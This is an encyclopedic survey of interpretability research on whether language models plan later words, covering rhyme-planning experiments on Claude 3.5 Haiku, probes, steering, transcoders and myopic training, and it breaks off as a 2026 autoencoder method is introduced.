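# Language models that choose an endpoint first and write toward it

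## How a model that writes one token at a time could aim at a later word

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece, called a token. Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude run on models of this kind. The model writes from left to right and does not go back to revise. In recent years, researchers have examined and altered the numbers inside the network while it writes, to find out whether it sometimes chooses a later word or answer before it picks the words that lead there. The question also matters for the reasoning that models write out for their users, because an explanation composed to reach a fixed answer is a poor record of where the answer came from.

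### Generating text

A token is a word or part of a word. Most common English words are a single token, while words in other languages are often split into more. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein in *Speech and Language Processing*. The line break at the end of a line of verse is also a token, and much of the research on rhyme concerns it.

Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In the textbook's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, or picks the most likely one, and adds it to the text. If it adds "all", the model runs again on the longer text and now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Each run of the model is called a forward pass, so a hundred-token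 answer takes a hundred forward passes.

A language model can carry a plan from one forward pass to the next inside the network, as well as in the text it writes. From the outside, only the token that each pass produces is visible. If that token were all that carried over, the model would have to keep any plan in the visible text or start again at every word.

### Layers, the residual stream and attention

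Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, put the usual number of layers at 12 to 96 or more. At each token position, the network starts with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token there. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The numbers it computes at every layer and position are its activations.

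*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each position as a residual stream, a channel that carries information between all the layers. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer writes into it stays there unless a later layer removes it. The vector can therefore hold several pieces of information at once, and some of them may concern tokens other than the one at that position.

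A layer has two main parts. One is a block of artificial neurons, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately. The other is attention, which moves information between positions. Jurafsky and Martin give a simplified formula for what attention delivers to position *i*:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position *j*, and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ sets how much position *i* takes from it. The network computes new weights for each text by comparing the vectors with one another. A real model runs many such operations in parallel, and each can copy different information from position *j*.

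The sum covers only positions up to *i*, so information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, and the activations at a position don't change as the model adds text. Attention in each layer uses the output of the layer below, so later positions can read a representation formed in layer 20 only from layer 21 upward. A representation that forms only after the last attention step can influence the next token, but later positions cannot read it.

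### How one representation could guide a whole line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

At the line break between the two lines, the model's immediate task is to predict "His", but the residual stream there also has room to represent "rabbit". If it did, attention could copy that information to the position of "His" when the model predicts "hunger", to the position of "hunger" when it predicts "was", and so on to the end of the line. The model would still emit one token per forward pass, but a representation computed once, before the second line existed, could influence every word in it.

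So the architecture permits a plan but does not require one. Every later forward pass also has access to the first line, so a model could recompute at each word that the next line should end in a rhyme for "grab it", and it might write the same verse that way.

It may seem odd that a network would learn to prepare for distant words when its training scores it on predicting the next one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, explain where the incentive comes from. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicted each token in a text. The parameters do their work at every position, and what they compute at position *i* affects the loss there, $\ell_i$, as well as the losses at later positions, which read from *i* through attention. If $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters as they act at position *i*,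 the training signal they receive is

$$\sum_{j \ge i} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The term with *j* = *i* rewards a good prediction of the next token. All the other terms reward computing something at *i* that helps with later predictions. Ordinary training therefore pushes toward preparation, but the formula doesn't determine how strong the push is or how it affects a given model.

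### Improvisation or planning

Rhyming verse suits the question well. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that general rules predict where a rhyme will fall and what kind of word it will be, but the words just before it don't determine which word it is. The second line of the carrot couplet has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a line about a man and a carrot.

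A model could write a line that rhymes and makes sense by improvising. It would write "His hunger was like a starving" considering only sense, and at the last position the rhyme and the topic would together favour "rabbit". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the company's researchers expected to find this. If the model plans instead, "rabbit" is already a candidate at the line break, and the model writes "like a starving" because those words lead up to an animal.

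The finished couplet is consistent with both improvisation and planning, but the two explanations predict different results if someone intervenes on the model while it is writing. If the model improvises, it doesn't use any representation of "rabbit" at the line break, so removing one should leave the line unchanged. If it plans, the removal should change the ending and perhaps the words before it.

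An intervention's value as evidence of planning depends heavily on its position in the text. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, observes that pushing a model toward a word at the position right before that word biases its output directly. This would work just as well on a model that never plans. An intervention at the line break can affect the rhyme only through attention and across several tokens, so its success is much better evidence of planning.

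A model could fall between the two accounts. It might choose the rhyme sound but not the word, keep several candidate words, or settle on a word halfway through the line. Researchers also define planning differently. Maar and colleagues count any early representation of a later word's properties, including the family of words it must rhyme with. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require a representation of a specific word or concept. A model that had chosen only the sound would meet the first definition but probably not the second.

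The plans discussed here never appear in the text. Maar and colleagues call this implicit planning, as opposed to explicit planning, where the model writes its plan down, for instance in a chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its final answer).

### Forward and backward planning

Planning a word has two parts. In forward planning, the model forms an early representation of a later word, and that representation causes it to produce the word. In backward planning, the model uses the same representation to choose intervening words that lead up to the later one. In the couplet, forward planning would mean that the representation of "rabbit" at the line break causes the model to write "rabbit" at the end, and backward planning would mean that it also causes the model to write "like a starving" first.

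A model can plan a later word without choosing the words before it to lead there, so that influence on the earlier words is harder to establish. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The network may well represent "Austin" as early as the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. But "is" would almost certainly have come next whatever the capital was called, so "Austin" may have played no part in choosing it. Many lines of verse raise the same difficulty, because when a phrase could lead to a dozen different endings, we can't tell from the phrase whether the model wrote it for one of them.

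To demonstrate backward planning, a researcher has to change the planned word and show that the middle of the line changes to suit the new ending. Maar and colleagues count backward planning as successful when the intermediate words make the planned word more likely, which rules out changes that merely disturb the line.

The idea resembles backward chaining, in which one starts from a goal and works out what must come just before it, then what must come before that, until one reaches something one can do now. Someone who lives forty minutes from the station and has a ten o'clock train to catch works out that they must leave by twenty past nine, and sets the alarm for half past eight. A model that picks "like a" because "rabbit" is coming would be taking one short step of this kind, and evidence of that step would not show that the model can manage a long chain.

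### What each method can prove

The simplest way to look for a plan is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a piece of information from a model's activations. Researchers might record the activations at the line break in thousands of couplets, note the word that ended each second line, and train the probe to predict that word. If the probe succeeds on couplets it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the ending.

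That information may be there for reasons other than planning. The line break comes just after "grab it", and a probe that picked up the sound of those words could guess "rabbit" from that sound alone. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore compares positions and uses the term "planning-compatible representation" only where a probe recovers the coming rhyme substantially better than it does elsewhere. Even then, the model may not use what the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, even though the task requires no planning.

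To show that a model uses information in its activations, researchers have to intervene. In steering, they add a direction to the activations, or remove one, while the model runs. For example, Maar and colleagues average the activations at the line break over many first lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and add the difference to the activations at the line break of a new poem. The model then continues without further intervention. They reason that if this position held nothing that mattered for the rhyme, changing it would not shift the rhyme in a predictable direction.

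Successful steering shows that later computation responds to such a signal at that position. It is weaker evidence that the model produces the signal there without intervention, especially if researchers had to push the activations far beyond their normal range. As a control, researchers can steer with a random direction of the same size, which should not have the same effect.

Activation patching avoids part of this problem by using activations that the network produced itself. Researchers run the model on two texts, say one that calls for a rhyme with "fright" and one that calls for a different rhyme. They copy the activations at a chosen layer and position from the second run into the first. If the first poem switches to the other rhyme, the copied activations carried what the model needed to produce it. *Where's the Plan?* reserves the term "causally active planning site" for a position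 that passes this test. The copied activations also carry other differences between the two runs, so the texts should be as alike as possible.

Both kinds of intervention require the researcher to know roughly what to change and where, and transcoders help with that. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. A transcoder is an auxiliary model that learns to imitate the network's MLPs using a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at any moment. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, so one that responds to rabbits in all sorts of texts is labeled a "rabbit" feature. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature takes input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and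 all later ones.

The researchers build an attribution graph from the active features, a map of how those features raised or lowered one another on the way to a particular output token. They can start from "rabbit" at the end of the couplet, trace the strongest influences back through the layers and across positions, and see whether any lead to the line break.

Such a graph describes the imitation, and the original network may work differently. When Ameisen and colleagues substituted their largest transcoder for the MLPs of an 18-layer test model, the resulting model and the original agreed on the most likely next token for only half of the prompts. The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they can show that information moved from the line break to the last word but not why it moved. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a fault that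 is more troubling for claims about planning, which are claims about chains of several steps. In a small artificial network whose workings were known, a cross-layer transcoder could reproduce the behaviour while turning such a chain into a sum of single steps.

Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as a source of hypotheses, and say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. If a graph shows a "rabbit" feature at the line break contributing to the last word of the couplet, they can test that hypothesis by suppressing the feature in Claude itself and seeing what line it writes instead.

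## 2023 to early 2025: future words read out of a model's activations

Before 2025, most research on planning in language models tried to predict future text from a model's activations. Researchers recovered information such as the next few tokens, the topic of the next paragraph and the rough length of an answer, but most didn't test whether the model itself used that information. Others studied how much ordinary training encourages a model to prepare for later tokens.

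### The next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied how much a single activation vector reveals about tokens beyond the next one. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New York City". It predicts "New" from the residual stream at "in", and the researchers asked whether that vector also contains information about "York".

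They trained a linear map to predict a later token from the vector at one layer. In another method, they ran the model on an unrelated prompt, replaced the vector at its last position with the one from "in", and let the model continue. Ordinary prompts such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" revealed less about later tokens than they hoped, so they also trained an artificial prompt, ten vectors long, to reveal more.

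With the trained prompt, the transplanted vector yielded the token after next in more than 48% of cases at the best layers, compared with 20.1% for guessing from the frequency of adjacent token pairs. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the immediate next token peaked at the last layer. Accuracy for the token after next also rose with the model's confidence in the next token, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when confidence was above 90%.

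These figures probably overstate what the vector itself contains. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. When they tested for "York", the input already included "New", and the rest of GPT-J still processed the transplanted vector and could compute "York" in doing so. The linear maps could do much less of this computation, and they were right only about a quarter of the time at the layer where the trained prompt did best.

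### The topic of the next paragraph

In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) applied the transplant to whole paragraphs. They had Google's Gemma 2 9B write 1,000 texts, each about one topic and then another, using 20 pairs of topics. They copied the activations from every layer at the double line break between the two paragraphs into a fresh run whose prompt was only a double line break.

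They then measured how far the new text was in meaning from the original second paragraph, on a scale where 0 is identical. Without the transplant, the average distance was 0.973. Giving the model the first word of the original paragraph instead reduced it to 0.616, and giving it the first two words reduced it to 0.303. Transplanting the activations at the line break reduced it to 0.214, slightly more than the first two words did.

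However, the prompt had named the second topic, so the model did not have to come up with it. More complex topics transferred only partly. For example, when the original paragraph was about recent findings in astrophysics, one transplanted run began with recent advances in artificial intelligence.

In a follow-up, *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tested how much detail the line break carries. They trained a linear map from the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, to a numerical summary that a separate model could turn back into text. The decoded paragraph was at least in a related subject area in 76% of cases, against 4% for text from a blank prompt. Only 3% of decoded paragraphs shared moderately specific details with the original, compared with 79% when the model rewrote the paragraph with the full context available.

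The same work examined when the second paragraph's topic appears. In Gemma 2 9B, transplants from tokens before the line break produced text with an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph. The similarity rose to 0.48 for transplants from the line break and 0.65 for those from after it. The model seems to turn to a new paragraph when it reaches the break, with little sign of earlier preparation.

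### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A model's activations might contain information about later text only because that information helps predict the next token. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", a model that retrieves the city's name to predict "New" also has most of what it needs to predict "York". Wu and colleagues call this explanation breadcrumbs. Their alternative is pre-caching, in which the model computes something now that is useful only for predicting a later token.

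They separated the two by changing how models train. From the training signal at position *i*, they removed the terms for the losses at later positions, which left only

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Later positions can still read from position *i* through attention, but training no longer rewards position *i* for being useful to them. The researchers call this myopic training. If breadcrumbs are enough, a myopic model should predict text about as well as an ordinary one. The difference between their losses, the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching improves prediction.

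They first tried an artificial task in which preparation pays. At each position *n*, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

The model only has to repeat its input when the switch is 0, but it needs the sines of the ten previous inputs when the switch is 1. A two-layer transformer can do this if each position computes the sine of its own input in the first layer and later positions collect the sines in the second. A position doesn't need its own sine for its own output. A model that doesn't compute the sines in advance has to compute all ten in a single layer.

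| Probability that the switch is 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error after ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Error after myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.26, so the myopic models had learned very little. Linear probes recovered the sine from the first layer of the ordinary models. The probes could not have computed it themselves, because $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ have almost no linear relationship. The model computed the sine even at *p* = 0.01, when there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will use it. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache when a task requires it.

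Preparing for later tokens helped much less in natural language. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, on 4.6 million passages with both ordinary and myopic training. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, which means the ordinary model gave the correct token about 13% more probability on average. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still got most of the benefit of context from breadcrumbs.

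The researchers also tested whether the ordinary GPT-2 model was less accurate on the current token because it was also preparing for later ones. They trained another network to predict only the current token while reading the ordinary model's activations at earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens reduced GPT-2's accuracy on the current one very little.

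Wu and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with size, and they concluded that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the larger models. This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 result because they took models that had already had ordinary training and trained them further in each way. All the training passages were also only 64 tokens long, too short to reveal preparation over longer distances.

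Pre-caching doesn't amount to planning a word, since a model can store a sine value for later without choosing anything. Backward planning could count partly as breadcrumbs, because a representation of "rabbit" that helps the model choose "starving" is useful for the current token as well as the later one.

### How training on finished text weakens the pressure to plan

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that ordinary training can fail to teach planning even when a task requires it. This training uses teacher-forcing, in which a model predicts each token of an existing text from all the correct earlier tokens rather than from its own output.

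If the carrot couplet were in the training data, the model would already have "His hunger was like a starving" as input when it predicted "rabbit". Those words and the first line make "rabbit" fairly easy to predict, so the model could get it right without having represented it any earlier. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this kind of shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

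The shortcut makes the earlier words harder to learn. A writer picks "starving" because an animal will appear later in the text, and a model would have to anticipate the animal to predict that word reliably. But once the model can predict the ending from the words just before it, training on the ending no longer helps the model learn to anticipate it. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the result as too little training signal for the crucial early decision.

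Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a small puzzle to test the argument. Several paths lead from a central node, and one ends at a goal. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them. The puzzle is easy to solve backward, since only one path leads from the goal to the centre.

Under teacher-forcing, the model sees the correct first step before it has to predict the second. From there each node has only one onward connection, which the model can copy from the list, so it learns to follow a path but not to choose one. When it later has to solve a puzzle alone, it picks a first step at random and follows that path to the end. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) recounts that GPT-2 and a smaller model of the same design failed to beat chance even with only two paths, as did Mamba,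 which has a different architecture.

In some settings the models succeeded when they had to predict several answer tokens at once without seeing the earlier ones. They were therefore able to solve the puzzle, and the training method had prevented them from doing so. Ordinary prose is a less extreme case than the puzzle, because early words usually help somewhat in predicting later ones, and later words are rarely certain. Good next-token prediction is therefore not evidence that a language model plans, though the result does not rule out planning.

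### Length, characters and answers predicted from the prompt

Other researchers looked for properties of an entire response before the model had written any of it. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, recorded activations at the end of the prompt in eight open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Four were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and four were versions with further training to follow instructions. The researchers trained small probes to predict six attributes of the coming response:

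- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- which of four animals would appear in a story
- which of five answers the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would be correct

For the instruction-following version of Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, predicted and actual response lengths had a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the probe ranked every response correctly. The correlation for the number of reasoning steps was 0.82. On prompts from a different dataset, the correlations fell to 0.64 for length and 0.66 for reasoning steps. Probes for the other four attributes beat random guessing but were also less accurate on new datasets.

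The models could not report this information themselves. When Dong and colleagues asked them to estimate the length of their answers, the base models did no better than chance and the others did only slightly better. Probes worked better on larger models within each family, but this trend did not hold across families.

If a model answers a yes-or-no question in the language of the prompt, a probe can tell "oui" from "yes" just by detecting French. To exclude this shortcut, the researchers required that the next token not reveal the attribute, and had the models write an explanation before choosing an answer.

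This precaution doesn't exclude information that comes from the question. A hard maths problem takes more steps than an easy one, so a probe that detected difficulty could predict the number of steps even if the model hadn't decided on a number. Difficulty would also help a probe predict whether an answer will be right. The choice of animal is harder to explain this way, although the opening sentence of a story may suggest one. The multiple-choice result also raises the question of whether a model settles on its answer before it reasons, which later experiments examined directly.

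Dong and colleagues also applied their probes while the models were writing. For the animals and the correctness of answers, the probes' accuracy started high, fell in the middle of the response and rose again near the end. They interpret the dip as a phase of local, token-by-token writing. Since they had trained the probes on activations from the prompt, the information may also have persisted in a form the probes did not detect.

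### How far ahead, and how many alternatives

A powerful probe may work out an answer that the activations do not explicitly hold. To avoid this problem, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured statistical dependence instead. In September 2025 they reported experiments on small transformers that they had trained themselves. An auxiliary network compressed the activations from the whole prompt into one of a limited set of codes, *A*. A second did the same for the last-layer activations at a later token, giving a code *B*. They then calculated the mutual information between the two:

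$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This is zero if knowing one code says nothing about the other, and it grows as each becomes more informative about the other.

For sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt's activations were most informative about the first token the model generated. Their mutual information with each generated token had dropped to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token after the first. In path-finding with two intermediate nodes, by contrast, the activations were more informative about the second node than the first, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare to working backward from the goal. With four intermediate nodes, the mutual information stayed comparatively high along the whole path.

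They also tested whether a model's activations held information about a correct path it did not write. Each path-finding problem had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. For problems that a model solved, they compared how much its prompt activations revealed about the unused correct path and about the decoy. With ordinary training, the ratio of the first to the second was 7.60 on short paths and 1.45 on long ones. The models apparently distinguished correct paths from the decoy, including the one they didn't write, though much less clearly when the paths were long.

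The models with ordinary training found a correct path in 92% of the short problems and 60% of the long ones. This result doesn't contradict Bachmann and Nagarajan, because the start and goal were always the same two tokens and either of two paths was correct. Training to predict several tokens at once raised accuracy on long paths to 85%, but did not consistently change the measures of planning.

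Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only for comparisons and warn against treating it as a direct measure of planning. Two sets of activations can share information because both reflect the same prompt. At a later position, the model can still attend to the list of connections in the prompt, so the activations there can depend on the prompt even if the model hadn't chosen the node in advance.

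### A predictable future without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen describe a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and their example shows why none of these results establishes planning. A probe could be trained to predict 14 from the model's activations after 4, five steps early, even though the model only adds two each time and need not represent 14 until it gets there. Transplanting activations would be just as misleading, since a fresh run that received the activations from 4 could continue with 6, 8 and 10.

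In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov and colleagues equate planning with the ability to decode upcoming content, so the counting model plans by their definition. They acknowledge that a sufficiently complex probe might infer plans that don't exist, and that a failed probe does not prove a plan is absent. Dong and colleagues use a stricter rule, which excludes the counting model because its next number is enough to predict all the others. Their rule would still count a model as planning if its prompt made the rest of the response predictable.

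Decoding experiments can narrow down where a plan might be and how much detail it could contain. Testing whether the model uses the plan requires intervening in the original run, as Lindsey and colleagues did with a planned rhyme in March 2025. The transplants described above also changed activations, but in a different, nearly empty context. They showed that the activations at a line break are enough to start a paragraph on the right topic in that context. They did not show what the model would have written in the original run without those activations.

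## March 2025: a rhyme word chosen before the line is written

Lindsey and colleagues looked for a planned rhyme inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They prompted it with the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line about the carrot. Taking the most likely token at every step produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to build an attribution graph for "rabbit", and tested what the graph suggested by changing features in the model itself.

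### From the sound of "it" to "rabbit"

Each link in an attribution graph has a number. Ameisen and colleagues define the link from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* as

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active the source feature is, and $w_{s\to t}$ is how strongly it pushes the target up or down in this text. The links into a feature add up to its total input, so researchers can see which earlier features contributed most. They discard the weak links and manually group features with similar roles, such as the "rabbit" features in this experiment.

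The researchers had expected improvisation, but an important part of the path to "rabbit" ran through the line break before the second line:

1. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et".
2. The rhyme features activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break.
3. The candidate features activate "say rabbit" features at the last position, after "starving".
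4. The "say rabbit" features raise the probability of the token "rabbit".

Other features in the full graph promote earlier sounds in the word, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" and "habit" share with "grab". The candidates therefore match more than the last syllable of the first line.

The "rabbit" features at the line break seem to be the ones the model uses for that word in any text. Unlike a "say rabbit" feature, they don't push the model to write the word immediately, since the next word is "His". In another poem, the researchers found an equivalent planning feature for "green", which responds to that word in many contexts, including misspellings. The model apparently represents a word it is going to write much as it represents a word it has just read.

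Lindsey and colleagues also found important information stored at line breaks and punctuation in other tasks. For example, features for harmful requests are often active on the line breaks between a user's message and the model's reply. The planned-word features were unusual because they were active only at the line break, while features often stay active over many neighbouring tokens.

### Changing the plan at the line break

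The researchers then tested the graph on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effect of any intervention, so they could not redraw the groups to fit the results.

In the first tests, the researchers changed features at the line break and measured the probability of the last word. They suppressed the features for the planned words or for the rhyme sound, and injected features for other words and rhyme sounds. These changes strongly affected which word the model predicted at the end of the line, as expected from the graph.

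In an intervention of this kind, the researchers first calculate what the MLPs would have produced if the chosen features had been weaker or stronger, and hold the MLP outputs at those values up to a chosen layer. From that layer on, the model runs normally. This method almost guarantees some of the predicted effects. For example, if a graph links feature A to feature B, suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B. Effects further on are more informative, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's actual output.

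To suppress a feature in these experiments, Ameisen and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its original value, because setting it to zero often changes the output too little. When they inject a feature, they often make it much more active than normal. They suspect they need such large changes because each intervention captures only part of the mechanism. The results therefore probably exaggerate how much the features contribute without intervention.

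### One position at a time

Lindsey and colleagues applied the same intervention at each token in turn to test whether its position mattered. They pushed the "rabbit" and "habit" features down and the "green" feature up, and recorded the probability that the model would predict a different last word. The intervention had an effect only at the line break.

Steering had no effect even just before the last word, where a feature that only raised the probability of writing "green" next would have worked best. The feature seems to work only at positions from which later computation retrieves a plan.

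The result also suggests that the model gets its plan for the last word directly from the line break. If it passed the plan along from one word to the next, injecting "green" at "hunger" or "like" might have changed the ending, but it did not. Suppression at those words is less informative, because the planned-word features are inactive there and it has little to remove.

The earlier words of the second line stayed the same throughout this test, so the test is evidence of forward planning but does not show whether the plan helped choose those words.

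### The word "like"

To test for backward planning, the researchers built a second attribution graph, starting from "like". The graph included the same "rabbit" features at the line break. They activated a group of features that usually come before comparisons such as "like a", and that group promoted "like".

"Like a" can lead to almost anything, so the words alone are weak evidence that the model was writing toward an animal. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit". Merely disrupting the model would not be expected to produce a word that led to the other candidate.

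The test also partly addresses the concern that cross-layer transcoders can misrepresent chains of several steps. The change appeared in the real model's text, so "rabbit" at the line break affects the choice of "like". It is less certain that the effect passes through the comparison features, as the graph indicates.

### Rewritten lines

The researchers then repeated their interventions at the line break and let the model write the whole second line. They sampled 500 lines for each intervention to estimate the probability of each last word. The estimates should be accurate to within about four percentage points, but they all concern the same couplet.

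The model changed the structure of the line to reach the new ending. Anthropic describes two of the results in its summary for general readers. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a sensible line ending in "habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". A model that chose its last word only when it got there, by rhyme and sense, would have had little reason to choose "green".

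To see whether this worked beyond the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, which would be 35 of 50 lines if they tried both words in every poem.

One of the poems begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Without intervention, Claude continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The two lines differ after the first two words. "A lone white" would be an odd lead-in to "night", but it suits an animal and makes "rabbit" a much more likely next word. This meets Maar and colleagues' condition for backward planning. With "green" injected, Claude changed the line from its first word, writing "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

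Other lines show less preparation for the final word. In a poem about a bot named Claude, injecting "green" produced "who tried to be helpful and green". The injection determined the last word, but the earlier words do little to lead up to it, since dozens of adjectives could follow "helpful and" and "green" is one of the stranger choices.

One of the "rabbit" injections that the researchers list as a success ended in "a timid hare". The feature may represent the animal as well as the word. If so, the plan could sometimes be a concept that more than one word can express. If the 70% includes near misses like this one, the rate for the exact word is somewhat lower.

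The 25-poem test shows that the model will often write toward a word injected at the line break, even when the line then fails to rhyme. It doesn't measure how often the model places a word there itself, because the model could follow an injected word even in a poem where it had not planned one.

### What "habit" adds to "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues argue that the model was doing more than predicting its own output, because two alternatives were active at the line break and pushing the model toward either one changed what it wrote. If they had found only "rabbit", it might have been a forecast, like the 14 that a probe can predict when a model is counting in twos.

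The model's activations at the line break included "habit", although the finished line ends in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that made sense and led to "habit". The activations therefore included a usable ending for a line the model would not otherwise have written. A probe scored against the finished couplet would count "habit" as a mistake.

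Planning is a better explanation than forecasting because the model represents more than one possible ending, and that representation helps determine which one it writes toward. Having two candidates would also be consistent with a forecast, since a weather forecast can give probabilities for two outcomes. But changing the candidates at the line break changed the poem, whereas changing a forecast doesn't change the weather.

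It is less clear how the model chooses "rabbit" over "habit." The interventions don't reveal a step in which it compares the two words and picks one, and the stronger candidate may just have more influence on each later token. Suppressing "rabbit" leaves the rhyme features in place, so the model might partly work out "habit" again from the sound instead of using a candidate it already had.

Lindsey and colleagues think Claude 3.5 Haiku holds alternative plans in parallel by activating several features at once. They doubt this could work for more complex plans unless features can also combine, because a model cannot have a separate feature ready for every plan it might need. They also call the planned word a goal, which is a stronger claim than is necessary to explain the rhyme experiments.

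### How far the result extends

The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. The first explanation is plausible, since Ameisen and colleagues say their transcoders are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might know. But the poetry experiments don't distinguish between the two, so Claude 3.5 Haiku could plan close to half of the poems or considerably more.

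The carrot couplet is also a selected example. Lindsey and colleagues chose their case studies from prompts where the method had worked, and call them a biased sample and "existence proofs". One clear case is enough to show that a language model can plan a rhyme, but not that it usually writes verse this way. Maar and colleagues call the work a qualitative study.

Jacopin describes further gaps in the position test. It used a single poem and one hand-picked feature for the injected word. The researchers did not report how strongly they steered the model or how probable the new ending was without steering. In Jacopin's own experiments on smaller models, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the model and transcoder. In one case, replacing the injected feature with another raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the starting probability.

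The steering setup could affect the comparison between positions. Ameisen and colleagues call their steering strengths "somewhat ad-hoc" and say that they typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. If they tuned the strength and layer for the line break, those settings may have suited other tokens less well. They also held the attention weights at their original values, so the test would miss any effect that works by changing where the model attends. Both points make it harder to conclude that no other position could have any influence, though neither explains why steering at the line break succeeded.

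Outside researchers cannot easily resolve these questions, because Claude 3.5 Haiku and the transcoder both belong to Anthropic. Jacopin notes that nobody outside the company has checked the position test in full, and his attempt to find the same site in small open models failed.

### The same couplet with another method

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic returned to the couplet with a method that does not use a transcoder. They trained two copies of a language model together. The first copy describes an activation vector in ordinary English, and the second is trained to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so the description has to carry much of the vector's information.

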